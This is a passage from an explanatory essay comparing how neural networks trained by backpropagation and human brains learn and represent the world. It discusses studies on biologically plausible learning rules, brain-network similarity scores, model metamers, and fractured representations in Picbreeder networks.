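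They illustrate the advantage with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led from the sight of the river to the expected sound. Some of those connections also lead to the smell, so the bear now expects less of the smell too, although that prediction was correct. With prospective configuration, the shared hidden activity drops before the connections change. The lower activity would make the network underpredict the smell, so the network strengthens the connection to the smell to compensate.

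In simulations, Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, as they presumably must in an animal. It also forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothing pictures. But their largest tests were small by current standards, and letting the activity settle for every example takes a lot of computation.

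They also compared the two methods with experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, some of them felt the "blue" push while the background was red. This changed how they compensated on the next blue trial, as if the push had reminded them of the blue background. A small network with prospective configuration reproduced this result. The same network trained by backpropagation did not, because its hidden unit for "blue" stayed inactive and so that unit's connections never changed.

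This is reasonable evidence that people work out what situation they are in before they learn from it. It's weaker evidence against backpropagation, because the network that failed was tiny and had learned only this task. A large network trained by backpropagation can also infer its situation from a few clues without changing its weights, as a language model does when it picks up a pattern from the examples in a question.

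Other researchers have designed circuits that would let a brain approximate backpropagation without separate phases. In the model by Max and colleagues, one population of neurons in each brain area represents things and another carries errors, and both work continuously. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes instead that feedback from higher areas acts on neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and guides learning by changing when the neurons fire in bursts. With these models, researchers can use experiments to find out whether the brain has the necessary wiring, rather than dismissing the idea as impossible.

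### Looking for error signals in the brain

The best evidence on the third objection comes from mice. A teaching signal specific to one neuron is hard to find without knowing what that neuron should be doing, so Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, assigned the neurons' roles themselves. In each mouse, they chose two groups of four or five neurons to control a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away.

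As six mice learned the task, the researchers compared signals in these neurons' outer dendrites with signals near their cell bodies. The dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively more active while the error was shrinking, and those of the unhelpful neurons were relatively more active while it was growing. A signal broadcast to every neuron would have affected both groups in the same way. When the researchers activated cells that inhibit the dendrites, this difference disappeared and the mice didn't learn properly.

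So at least some neurons in the cortex receive signals suited to their own role, which makes the third objection much weaker. This doesn't show that the mice were using backpropagation. The signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself, and nobody yet knows where the signals come from. Inhibiting the dendrites also made the neurons less active overall, so it may have disrupted learning for other reasons. Most importantly, the chosen neurons controlled the pattern directly, while the hard problem that backpropagation solves is how to correct units many layers away from the output.

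Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for traces of that process in two existing sets of human brain recordings. In one, eight people each viewed 10,000 photographs of natural scenes in a powerful fMRI scanner, which shows where the brain is active. In the other, four people viewed 22,500 pictures during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when it is active.

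The researchers gave pictures to a vision network called DINOv3, which learns without labels by training one network to match the output of another. For each picture they recorded the activity of every layer and the gradients, the error signals that backpropagation sends back through the layers. They then fitted a linear formula that predicted the brain's response from either the activity or the gradients, and tested it on pictures they held back. They repeated the main tests on seven more vision models, some trained to label pictures, one to fill in missing parts and some to match pictures with text.

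If the brain used something like backpropagation, a network's gradients should predict some brain activity. That activity should occur later than the activity the network's forward pass predicts, and it should appear in higher brain areas before lower ones.

The gradients of all eight models predicted brain activity, including some that the forward activity could not explain, mostly in higher visual areas and between about half a second and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared. But the gradients matched the brain in the wrong order. As in earlier studies, the forward activity of early layers matched areas near the start of the visual system, and that of deeper layers matched areas further along. The correlation between an area's distance along the system and the depth of its best-matching layer was 0.35 for forward activity and −0.27 for gradients, so the gradients' order was, if anything,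 reversed. In the MEG data, the forward activity of deeper layers matched the brain later than that of early layers, but the gradients of all layers matched it best at the same time, when the last layer's forward activity did.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may arrive at similar representations by different ways of learning. This is probably right, but their experiment tests it only indirectly. The gradients measured DINOv3's errors at its own task, and nobody knows what goal the brain's learning serves. A brain that used backpropagation for a different goal would produce different gradients. The participants may also have had little to learn from each picture. The researchers reduced the MEG recordings to 30 samples a second, which was enough to show the order of the forward layers, but errors that crossed the visual system within 33 milliseconds would have looked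 simultaneous. The gradients did predict brain activity, but this is only weak evidence for backpropagation, because gradients also contain information about the picture. The results are evidence against a slow, orderly backward pass like DINOv3's, but we can conclude much less from them about the approximations described above.

### Four learning rules and the same brain scans

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) tested whether the learning rule affects what a network learns. It trained identical networks with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity, then compared them all with the same brains. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which has been observed in real neurons, strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it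 when the order is reversed.

The networks were small image classifiers, which Leutenegger trained on 8,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. An untrained network with random weights served as a control. The brain data came from three people who had seen 720 pictures in an fMRI scanner. For each pair of pictures, Leutenegger measured how differently a network responded to the two, did the same for each person's brain, and calculated how well the two sets of differences agreed. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The bottom row of the table shows how well the people agreed with one another, which gives a rough idea of what counts as a good score.

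| Training | Accuracy on new pictures | V1 (first visual area of the cortex) | LOC (responds to objects) | IT (a higher visual area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Spike timing | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
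| Agreement between people | | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Leutenegger has since found that the untrained network's apparent easy win in V1 depends on how one does the analysis. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that the lead vanished when the networks were given the pictures at 32 pixels across, the size used in training, instead of 224. The average brightness of each picture, a single number, scored 0.054, as well as any of the networks. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), Leutenegger then used a different method, fitting a formula to predict the activity of each small block of brain tissue from the network's activity. The backpropagation network now beat the untrained one, and did so again for all eight people in a second set of scans. In the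 original scans it also beat the networks trained by the other three rules, although a simple measure of brightness and contrast beat all the networks.

The results for LOC are more useful. Networks trained by backpropagation, predictive coding and spike timing all matched the brain better there than the untrained network did, and the one trained by feedback alignment came close. Leutenegger found no reliable difference between the four trained networks. In IT, even the trained and untrained networks were indistinguishable.

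These results don't show that the learning rule is irrelevant. All the scores in LOC and IT were below the level of agreement between people, one of the three people gave a weak signal, and such small networks may have learned too little to reveal a difference. The rules also produced networks of very different ability, so comparing the rules partly meant comparing good classifiers with bad ones. Leutenegger also used backpropagation to train the final layers of the predictive coding and spike-timing networks. Still, nothing here suggests that backpropagation makes a network less like a brain, and where the rules did differ under the more careful method, backpropagation made the network more like one.

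A convincing test would need larger networks that had reached equal skill through different learning rules. That is difficult because, as Leutenegger notes, the more brain-like rules don't yet scale to large datasets.

### Does backpropagation pack in more knowledge?

Hinton has suggested that backpropagation may be better than whatever the brain does. In an interview with Scott Pelley, quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Yet the chatbot, he said, knows far more than any person, which "suggests it's got a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". In a 2023 lecture abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, he wrote that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Together, those figures would mean that a chatbot stores at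 least 100,000 times more knowledge per connection than a brain does.

This would matter for understanding as well as for memory. According to *How will AI change the world?*, the investment firm Hg's account of an event where Hinton spoke, he argued that fitting so much knowledge into so few connections forces a network to find deep analogies. A network that has to store facts about thousands of subjects can save space by using what those subjects have in common. If understanding is a kind of compression, as Wilkenfeld holds, networks might in this respect understand more than we do.

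But a chatbot's knowledge may come more from how much it has read than from how it learns. Reading 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large language model, would take a person about 57,000 years at 250 words a minute without a break. According to the lecture abstract itself, chatbots have greater knowledge because thousands of identical copies can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. People can't do this, whatever learning rule the brain uses. No one has read as much text as a chatbot, so we can't tell whether a brain could store as much from it.

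The brain also has a different problem to solve, because it has many connections and little experience to learn from. Someone who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience, or 40,000 connections for every second. A model with a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text has only a tenth of a weight for each token. When connections are plentiful and experience is scarce, a good learning rule should use connections freely if this helps it learn more from each experience. Storing little knowledge per connection would then not be a defect. Many of the brain's connections also do work that a quiz doesn't measure, such as controlling the hands or recognising a friend's walk.

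Hinton may still be right that backpropagation is the better rule, since it works extremely well and no known alternative scales as far. But his figures compare systems that have had very different experiences, so they don't establish that it is better. A network that stores a lot of knowledge also may not organise it well, and whether gradient descent splits skills into disconnected pieces is a separate question.

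Researchers disagree about whether the brain learns from less data than networks trained by backpropagation. Song and colleagues say that backpropagation needs many more exposures than the brain to learn something. A speaker in a talk posted by Rose-Hulman objects that people used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing. The speaker says the difference is much smaller if the undergraduate and a large language model are given the same new task. This seems a fairer comparison, since the undergraduate also arrives with years of learning and whatever evolution has built in. But it compares how the two use what they already know, and the model needed an enormous amount of text to acquire that knowledge.

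### Other suspects

Language models differ from people in many ways besides the learning rule. They have a different training objective, learn from a different amount and kind of data, usually have no body, and have weights that stay fixed after training. Any of these differences could produce a different kind of understanding, so comparing a chatbot with a person doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

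An experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, published in *Nature* in 2023, shows how much a network's abilities can change while the learning rule stays the same. It tested recombination, the ability to use familiar parts in new arrangements. Someone who learns a new verb, for example, can immediately do the action twice or backwards. Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks couldn't recombine parts reliably, and ordinary networks had often failed such tests.

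Lake and Baroni gave people a few instructions in an invented language, in which one word might stand for a red circle and another might mean "do that three times". The participants then had to work out combinations they hadn't seen, and got about 81% right. Lake and Baroni also used ordinary backpropagation to train a standard network on many such puzzles, each with its own invented language. Memorising one language didn't help with the next, so the network could reduce its loss only by learning to work out new words and combine them. It did about as well as the people and made some of the same mistakes.

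The similar mistakes are less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included human-like errors in some training examples. The network also had trouble with sequences longer than those it had trained on. But it used the same learning rule as the networks that had failed, so backpropagation can't have been why they failed. The puzzles had changed what a network needed to learn to do well.

Raugel and several of the same colleagues varied the data more systematically in a 2025 study of DINOv3. They trained versions that differed in size, length of training and type of picture (ordinary photographs, satellite images or images of cells). All three factors affected how closely the finished network matched human brain activity, and the largest models trained longest on ordinary photographs matched it best. Every version learned by backpropagation, so the learning rule can't explain these differences.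 The study didn't measure how much a different rule would have changed the match.

A network's lack of a body is also independent of its learning rule, because engineers can use backpropagation to train a robot or a network that learns from video. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera worn by one young child. When they gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a network trained by backpropagation can learn to connect words with sights from a small part of one child's experience. It doesn't settle how much a body matters, because the network, unlike the child, couldn't reach for things or ask questions.

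Fixed weights may be the exception, because they could partly result from the learning rule. Developers have other reasons to stop training a model when they release it, such as cost and the need to test what they sell, and backpropagation does not require them to stop. But a network that keeps learning by backpropagation tends to lose old skills as it gains new ones, which makes continual learning risky. In simulations by Song and colleagues, prospective configuration reduced this forgetting. If it did the same in large networks, a different rule could make it practical for a model to keep learning from experience, as people do.

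## Do networks and people represent things alike?

Two systems that learn by different procedures can still represent the world in much the same way. To check whether a network and a brain do, researchers compare which things each represents as similar and which as different. They can't match the network's units with the brain's neurons one by one, because nobody knows which unit should correspond to which neuron, or whether any should.

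### How to compare two systems

The simplest comparison uses a psychologists' task called odd-one-out. If someone is shown pictures of a lizard, a dog and a fern and picks out the fern, they treat the lizard and the dog as the most similar pair. Researchers feed a network the same three pictures, record the activity of one layer for each, and find the two patterns that are most alike. The remaining picture is the network's odd one out.

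With more items, researchers can rank every pair from closest to furthest. Here is an invented example, with a person who sorts things by what they are and a network that sorts them mostly by colour and texture:

| Pair | Person's rank | Network's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 1 | 4 |
| Fern and lime | 2 | 2 |
| Lizard and fern | 3 | 1 |
| Lizard and lime | 4 | 3 |
| Dog and fern | 5 | 5 |
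| Dog and lime | 6 | 6 |

One kind of score counts shared nearest neighbours. For both the person and the network, the dog's nearest neighbour is the lizard and the lime's is the fern. The nearest neighbours of the lizard and the fern differ, so the score is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Choosing neighbours at random would give 0.33 on average. Another score correlates the two full rankings, much as Leutenegger did with brain scans. Here that score is 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

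Neither score shows why a system represents two things as similar, or whether it uses the similarity for anything. Both scores also depend on which items are tested. If the items were ten dogs and ten limes, almost any system would separate the two groups and appear to represent them as people do.

The size of the networks can distort the scores too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that scores for overall layout rise with the number of units in a layer, even when the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that each one is paired with the wrong partner, measure how high the score gets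 by luck, and count only the excess.

### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared representation, whatever data they train on. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, and networks that learn enough from either should end up with similar statistical models of it.

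"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that the more capable ones represented pictures more alike. It also compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision networks were given the pictures and the language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, the study counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with the vision networks.

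Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. A network that must do many tasks has fewer possible solutions than one that does a single task, a larger network is more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions over complicated ones. They also give a mathematical argument for one family of networks, which learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Such a network does best when the similarity it gives to two things, *a* and *b*, is, up to a constant,

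log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This measure compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose snow appears in 10% of scenes, sledges in 2%, and both in 1%. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.2% of scenes, so they co-occur five times as often as expected, and their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, snow and sledges would co-occur equally often in the pictures and in the text. Both networks would then learn the same similarities without being trained on each other's data.

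Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them. They got a similar arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs. The language model finding is a good reply to the octopus story because it shows that text can carry some of the structure of an experience the reader has never had.

But scenes and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that words may never convey what it's like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The agreement they measured was also modest. It reached 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.01. At 0.16, a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and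 1 was noise or a real difference.

### Broad agreement, different details

Later work suggests that much of the gap is real. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for network size, the evidence that the overall layouts were converging largely disappeared, but the shared nearest neighbours remained.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then tested how close those neighbours were. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour might be the only other vehicle, so two systems can agree because there are few alternatives. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many cars in the collection, both systems can find a sensible match without agreeing. A vision network's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's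 may be a caption about the same make of car.

A larger collection makes the test harder for any two networks, so Koepke and colleagues also compared vision networks with each other and language models with each other. Those pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between pictures and text held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. So vision networks and language models group items into similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

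The detail missing from short captions doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. When Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words with the help of another AI model, agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then the correlation between the full rankings was still only 51–58% of that between two vision networks.

Researchers also disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more like vision networks. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off in recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it continues if the image captions are good. With careful human descriptions, the correlation between language models' scores on a general knowledge test and their agreement with the vision network DINOv3 was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia's captions.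 *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) explains why captions matter. A model's representation of a caption reflects both the scene and the caption's particular wording, so a raw agreement score mixes real disagreement about the scene with sensitivity to wording.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they measured the broad kind of agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. Even on that measure, the best pairings of a vision network with a language model scored a little over 0.3, while pairs of networks that handled the same kind of data scored about 0.5.

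These vision networks and language models all learned by backpropagation, but they match each other less closely than they match networks of their own type. The learning rule alone therefore doesn't determine how a network represents things, and a good part of the representation must come from the data. A person has learned from sights, words and much else, so we shouldn't expect a close match with a network trained on only one of these.

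What people learn through their bodies seems to be the hardest thing to learn from text. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words on many scales. The models' ratings were close to people's on abstract qualities such as emotion, less close on sensory qualities, and least close on how we use our bodies to interact with a thing. Models that had also trained on images did better on qualities related to vision. This suggests that the gap comes at least partly from missing experience, and that engineers can narrow it without changing the learning rule.

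### Comparing networks with people

Networks could converge with one another and still differ from people, so we also need to compare them with people directly. For some material, such as shapes, the match can be good. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that networks of various designs and sizes could closely match people's judgements, although the best-matching layer varied with the kind of network.

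Networks agree with people less about everyday objects, especially when the objects are broadly different. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked people and vision networks to pick the odd one out of three pictures. The pictures showed three broadly different things, three things from the same category, or two things from one category and one from another. For broadly different things, the networks matched the most common human answer between 36% and 57% of the time, compared with 62% agreement among people and 33% for guessing. When two of the three pictures came from the same category, networks trained on labels or captions mostly did about as well as people.

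So these networks can distinguish a lizard from a fern but don't group a lizard with a dog as people do. In one of them, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. The comparison between pictures and text found nearly the opposite, with broad categories matching but details differing. The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. A vision network and a language model can both put cars near other cars, which is enough for them to share neighbours, without matching people's judgments about whether a car is more like a bicycle or a cow.

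Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to remove the difference. They adjusted one network's representations with a linear formula, which they fitted to 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that some 12,000 people had made about 1,854 objects. They used the adjusted network to make ten million odd-one-out choices about other photographs, then trained several more networks to imitate those choices.

On the broad questions, the retrained networks matched the most common human answer 66–69% of the time, which is more often than people agree with one another. This is possible because a system that learns the majority view can predict it better than a typical person does. The networks also became unsure about the questions that people took longer to answer. In 32 of 40 comparisons, retraining improved their ability to learn new categories from a single labelled picture each.

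This is strong evidence against a fixed difference between networks and people, at least for this kind of judgement. A linear formula can stretch, rotate and mix what a network already represents, but it can't add new distinctions. So the first network must already have represented much of what people use to group animals, but given it too little weight. The retraining also used gradient descent, so the learning rule can produce the human arrangement when the training rewards it, which the ordinary training tasks hadn't done much. But the researchers trained the networks to make human-like choices, so the match doesn't show that they reach those choices as people do.

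### Texture and shape

In work from 2018 and 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always went by the shape and called it a cat, while standard image networks usually went by the texture and called it an elephant.

The same researchers showed that networks don't have to prefer texture. They repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify anything, and a network trained on them relied much more on shape. Scale also helped. In 2023 Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, a very large vision network, went by shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96% for people. The preference for texture came largely from the training data, and it has shrunk a great deal without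 anyone replacing backpropagation.

Training on repainted pictures can correct this, but it doesn't make a network see as we do. A different kind of test shows another difference between networks and people, which that training doesn't change.

### Noise that a network can't tell from a picture

A computer screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light. The mixture excites the cells in our eyes as yellow light would, so we can't tell the two apart. Scientists call such pairs metamers, meaning physically different things that a system responds to identically. Metamers show which differences the system ignores.

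Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded the activity that a natural picture caused at one stage of a network. Then they started from random noise and, keeping the network's weights fixed, used gradient descent to change the noise's pixels until it caused almost the same activity at that stage. Each stage of these networks receives input only from the stage before it, so the later stages matched too, as did the network's final answer.

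If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still be able to recognise the altered noise. Feather and colleagues had groups of about twenty people sort such images into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original pictures, and people recognised them. Metamers from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people did little better than chance, although the network classified them as readily as the originals. The result was the same for networks that recognise speech, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise. Metamers were no easier to recognise when they came from networks that had learned without labels or had been trained on repainted pictures to rely on shape.

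These results show that a similarity score can miss large differences. Three of the networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, yet people couldn't recognise the metamers generated from their late layers. Similarity scores are based on natural pictures, and two systems can represent all of those alike while representing every other image differently. Training also uses only natural pictures, so it penalises a network for misclassifying a photograph of a dog but not for classifying a patch of noise as a dog.

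People recognised metamers much more often when they came from networks given adversarial training, though still less often than natural pictures. In this training, a program repeatedly searches for tiny changes to a picture that would make the network misclassify it, and the network then trains on the altered picture with the right label. Training with random changes of the same size didn't help. The improvement wasn't simply due to the networks being harder to fool, because among the adversarially trained networks, the hardest to fool didn't reliably have the most recognisable metamers.

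Much of the discrepancy between networks and people comes from quirks of individual networks, rather than from a way of seeing that networks share and people lack. When Feather and colleagues showed one network's metamers to other networks, the others usually couldn't recognise them either. The metamers that were easier for other networks to recognise were also easier for people.

People might have such quirks too, but finding a metamer requires complete access to a system's inner workings, which nobody has for a human brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that the quirks are unavoidable in recognising things, because changes to training and design reduced them so much. That seems reasonable, but it's an argument about what recognition requires, and nobody has yet measured how people would do on the same test.

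### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Differences between what networks and people perceive also matter for everyday use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

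The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the five models' average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. Some of this drop is expected, because a system that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The same five models solved every family at least once when they had several chances, so they mostly had the ability but did not apply it every time.

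Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the errors start in how the model represents the picture, since a model can't easily infer a detail that is missing from its representation. This is only indirect evidence, though, because nobody measured how similar these models' representations are to ours.

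The exam is also deliberately unfair to machines. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. People would also do badly on a test built from pictures that had fooled people, because it would be full of optical illusions. So we can't use the exam to estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It does show that the best models of late 2026 still make some mistakes that few people would make, and that these are now rare enough that researchers have to search for them.

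### Similar arrangements and understanding

The formula that explains why networks might converge also shows why a human-like arrangement is limited evidence of understanding. A system can learn that snow goes with sledges, or Sydney with hot Decembers, by tracking what occurs together. A student could sort cards about the seasons perfectly on that basis and still not know what would happen if the Earth's axis weren't tilted. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, a good arrangement is evidence of conceptual understanding but not of principled understanding.

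Herbst and colleagues found that language models that agreed more with vision networks did better on tests of general knowledge and school science, but they found no reliable link with mathematical word problems. Knowing which things go together helps with the science questions, but it helps much less with problems that have to be worked out in several steps.

Philosophers also object that we can't learn what a representation is about from a shared arrangement alone. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported agreement may be chance correlation, and that the hypothesis needs a better account of what gives a representation its content. For example, you could draw a map from a table of distances between towns, but without the names, you couldn't tell that the dots were towns. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different systems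 share structure but denies that this structure is a deeper reality like Plato's. I think both are right, though the objection counts more against the stronger reading of the hypothesis than against the networks. If a representation gets its content from what training selected it to track, as Mollo and Millière hold, then similarity scores don't need to supply it.

Arranging representations differently doesn't rule out understanding either. Two astronomers can picture the seasons differently and both understand them. How a network turns a representation into an answer matters more, and similarity scores don't show whether it uses one general mechanism or many separate ones.

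## Does gradient descent split one skill into disconnected pieces?

Gradient descent can produce a network that does a job perfectly using disconnected pieces. Researchers have shown this clearly in small networks that draw pictures, but it is much less certain that large language models are organised the same way. The cause seems to be the training goal more than backpropagation itself.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

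*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of what the network does. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to make such a record.

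The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network, and chose one or more as parents. The site then made 15 new pictures by randomly altering the chosen networks and sometimes crossing them. The networks started small and grew, since an alteration could add a unit or a connection as well as change a weight. Visitors didn't need a target in mind, and they could continue from pictures that others had published. The skull's earliest ancestors were symmetrical patterns, and later ones looked something like a face.

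Kumar and colleagues made the copy by first rewriting the bred network as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same calculation. They then gave this layout new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the copy's picture looked identical to the original. The layout could represent the bred network's solution, so gradient descent could in principle have found it.

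They then drew every unit in both networks as a picture, colouring each pixel by the unit's activity there. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network uses only 24 different patterns. The copy's units show an irregular patchwork, and left-right symmetry doesn't appear until the output, after 12 layers.

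A made-up face shows how two networks can draw the same thing so differently. Let *x* be the horizontal distance from the middle of the face, negative on the left, and let *f* be a narrow bump that equals 1 at zero and falls quickly to almost nothing on either side. Here are two ways to draw a pair of eyes:

- with one mechanism: f(|x| − 0.3)
- with two mechanisms: f(x − 0.3) + f(x + 0.3)

Both versions put an eye 0.3 from the middle on each side. In the one-mechanism version, you can move both eyes further apart by changing a single number, while in the other version, changing one number moves only one eye.

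Kumar and colleagues call the tidy kind of organisation a unified factored representation. It is unified because each skill, such as making the two sides match, has one mechanism, and factored because independent skills stay apart, so the mouth can change without disturbing the eyes. They call the opposite a fractured entangled representation, in which one skill is split into redundant pieces and unrelated skills interfere with each other. They compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code that does the same job slightly differently in each file.

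### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues next varied single weights and redrew the picture each time. In the bred network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the copy, every weight they changed distorted the picture in a meaningless way, and the symmetry almost always broke. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network swung the stem around the top of the apple, while weights in its copy often altered the stem, body and colour together. The researchers picked the examples to show each network at its best, and published the full set.

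A network can spread a clear feature over many units, so inspecting single units and weights could miss order in the copy. The researchers therefore also looked at combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, and the bred network still changed in sensible ways. The disorder also appeared in networks that used only ReLU, so the unusual functions in Picbreeder's units didn't cause it.

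But the test favours the bred network. Breeding alters networks at random over many generations and keeps the results that people like, so a network whose picture was ruined whenever a weight changed would have left few descendants. The copy was trained only to match the finished picture, so its training didn't select for tolerance to weight changes.

The disorder makes no difference to drawing this particular skull, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it affects what a network can learn or invent next. If a network does arithmetic one way in calculus problems and another way in physics problems, a better method learned in calculus won't help with physics. That seems plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly, because it shows what happens when somebody changes each network slightly. A fuller test would train both networks to draw something new and compare how quickly they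 learned.

### Is gradient descent to blame?

Kumar and colleagues say that fracture is probably not exclusive to gradient descent. They suspect that the cause is training directly towards one fixed target, by any method. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to reproduce Picbreeder images, but with each image set as the target and without people selecting images along the way. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This is only weak evidence that evolution also produces fractured networks when it has a fixed target, because a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one.

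The order of learning may explain why. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th steps, long before the skull itself, so every image bred later could build on it. A network trained directly on the finished skull improves whichever pixels are wrong. If it learns the two sides separately, its loss does not reward merging them afterwards.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues from theory that minimising prediction error systematically produces fractured, entangled representations, because many different internal arrangements fit the same observations. The earlier network with two weights is a small example, since it had many perfect solutions. But having many solutions shows only that training allows a messy arrangement, not that it usually produces one. Thomas leaves experiments to later work.

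Another possibility is that the human breeders made the difference, because people like symmetry. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its visitors with AI models that can process images. Ten models worked in parallel on a shared collection. Each chose parents for 20 generations, then published a titled picture, while other instances of the models rated the results. Earle and colleagues compared the collection with 9,758 pictures that people had published on the original site.

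The AI breeders discovered recognisable objects, but Earle and colleagues judged the human collection to be more diverse and evocative. People also took bigger leaps. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while an AI line reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The standard AI breeders scored 0.614 on a measure of visual variety, almost the same as random choice at 0.612. Breeders given 1,000 different personalities in their instructions scored 0.665. These results suggest that people contributed something to Picbreeder that is hard to replace. They don't establish whether human choice made the networks' internal structure tidy, because the study mainly measured the pictures and their family tree.

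### Gradient descent with a second goal

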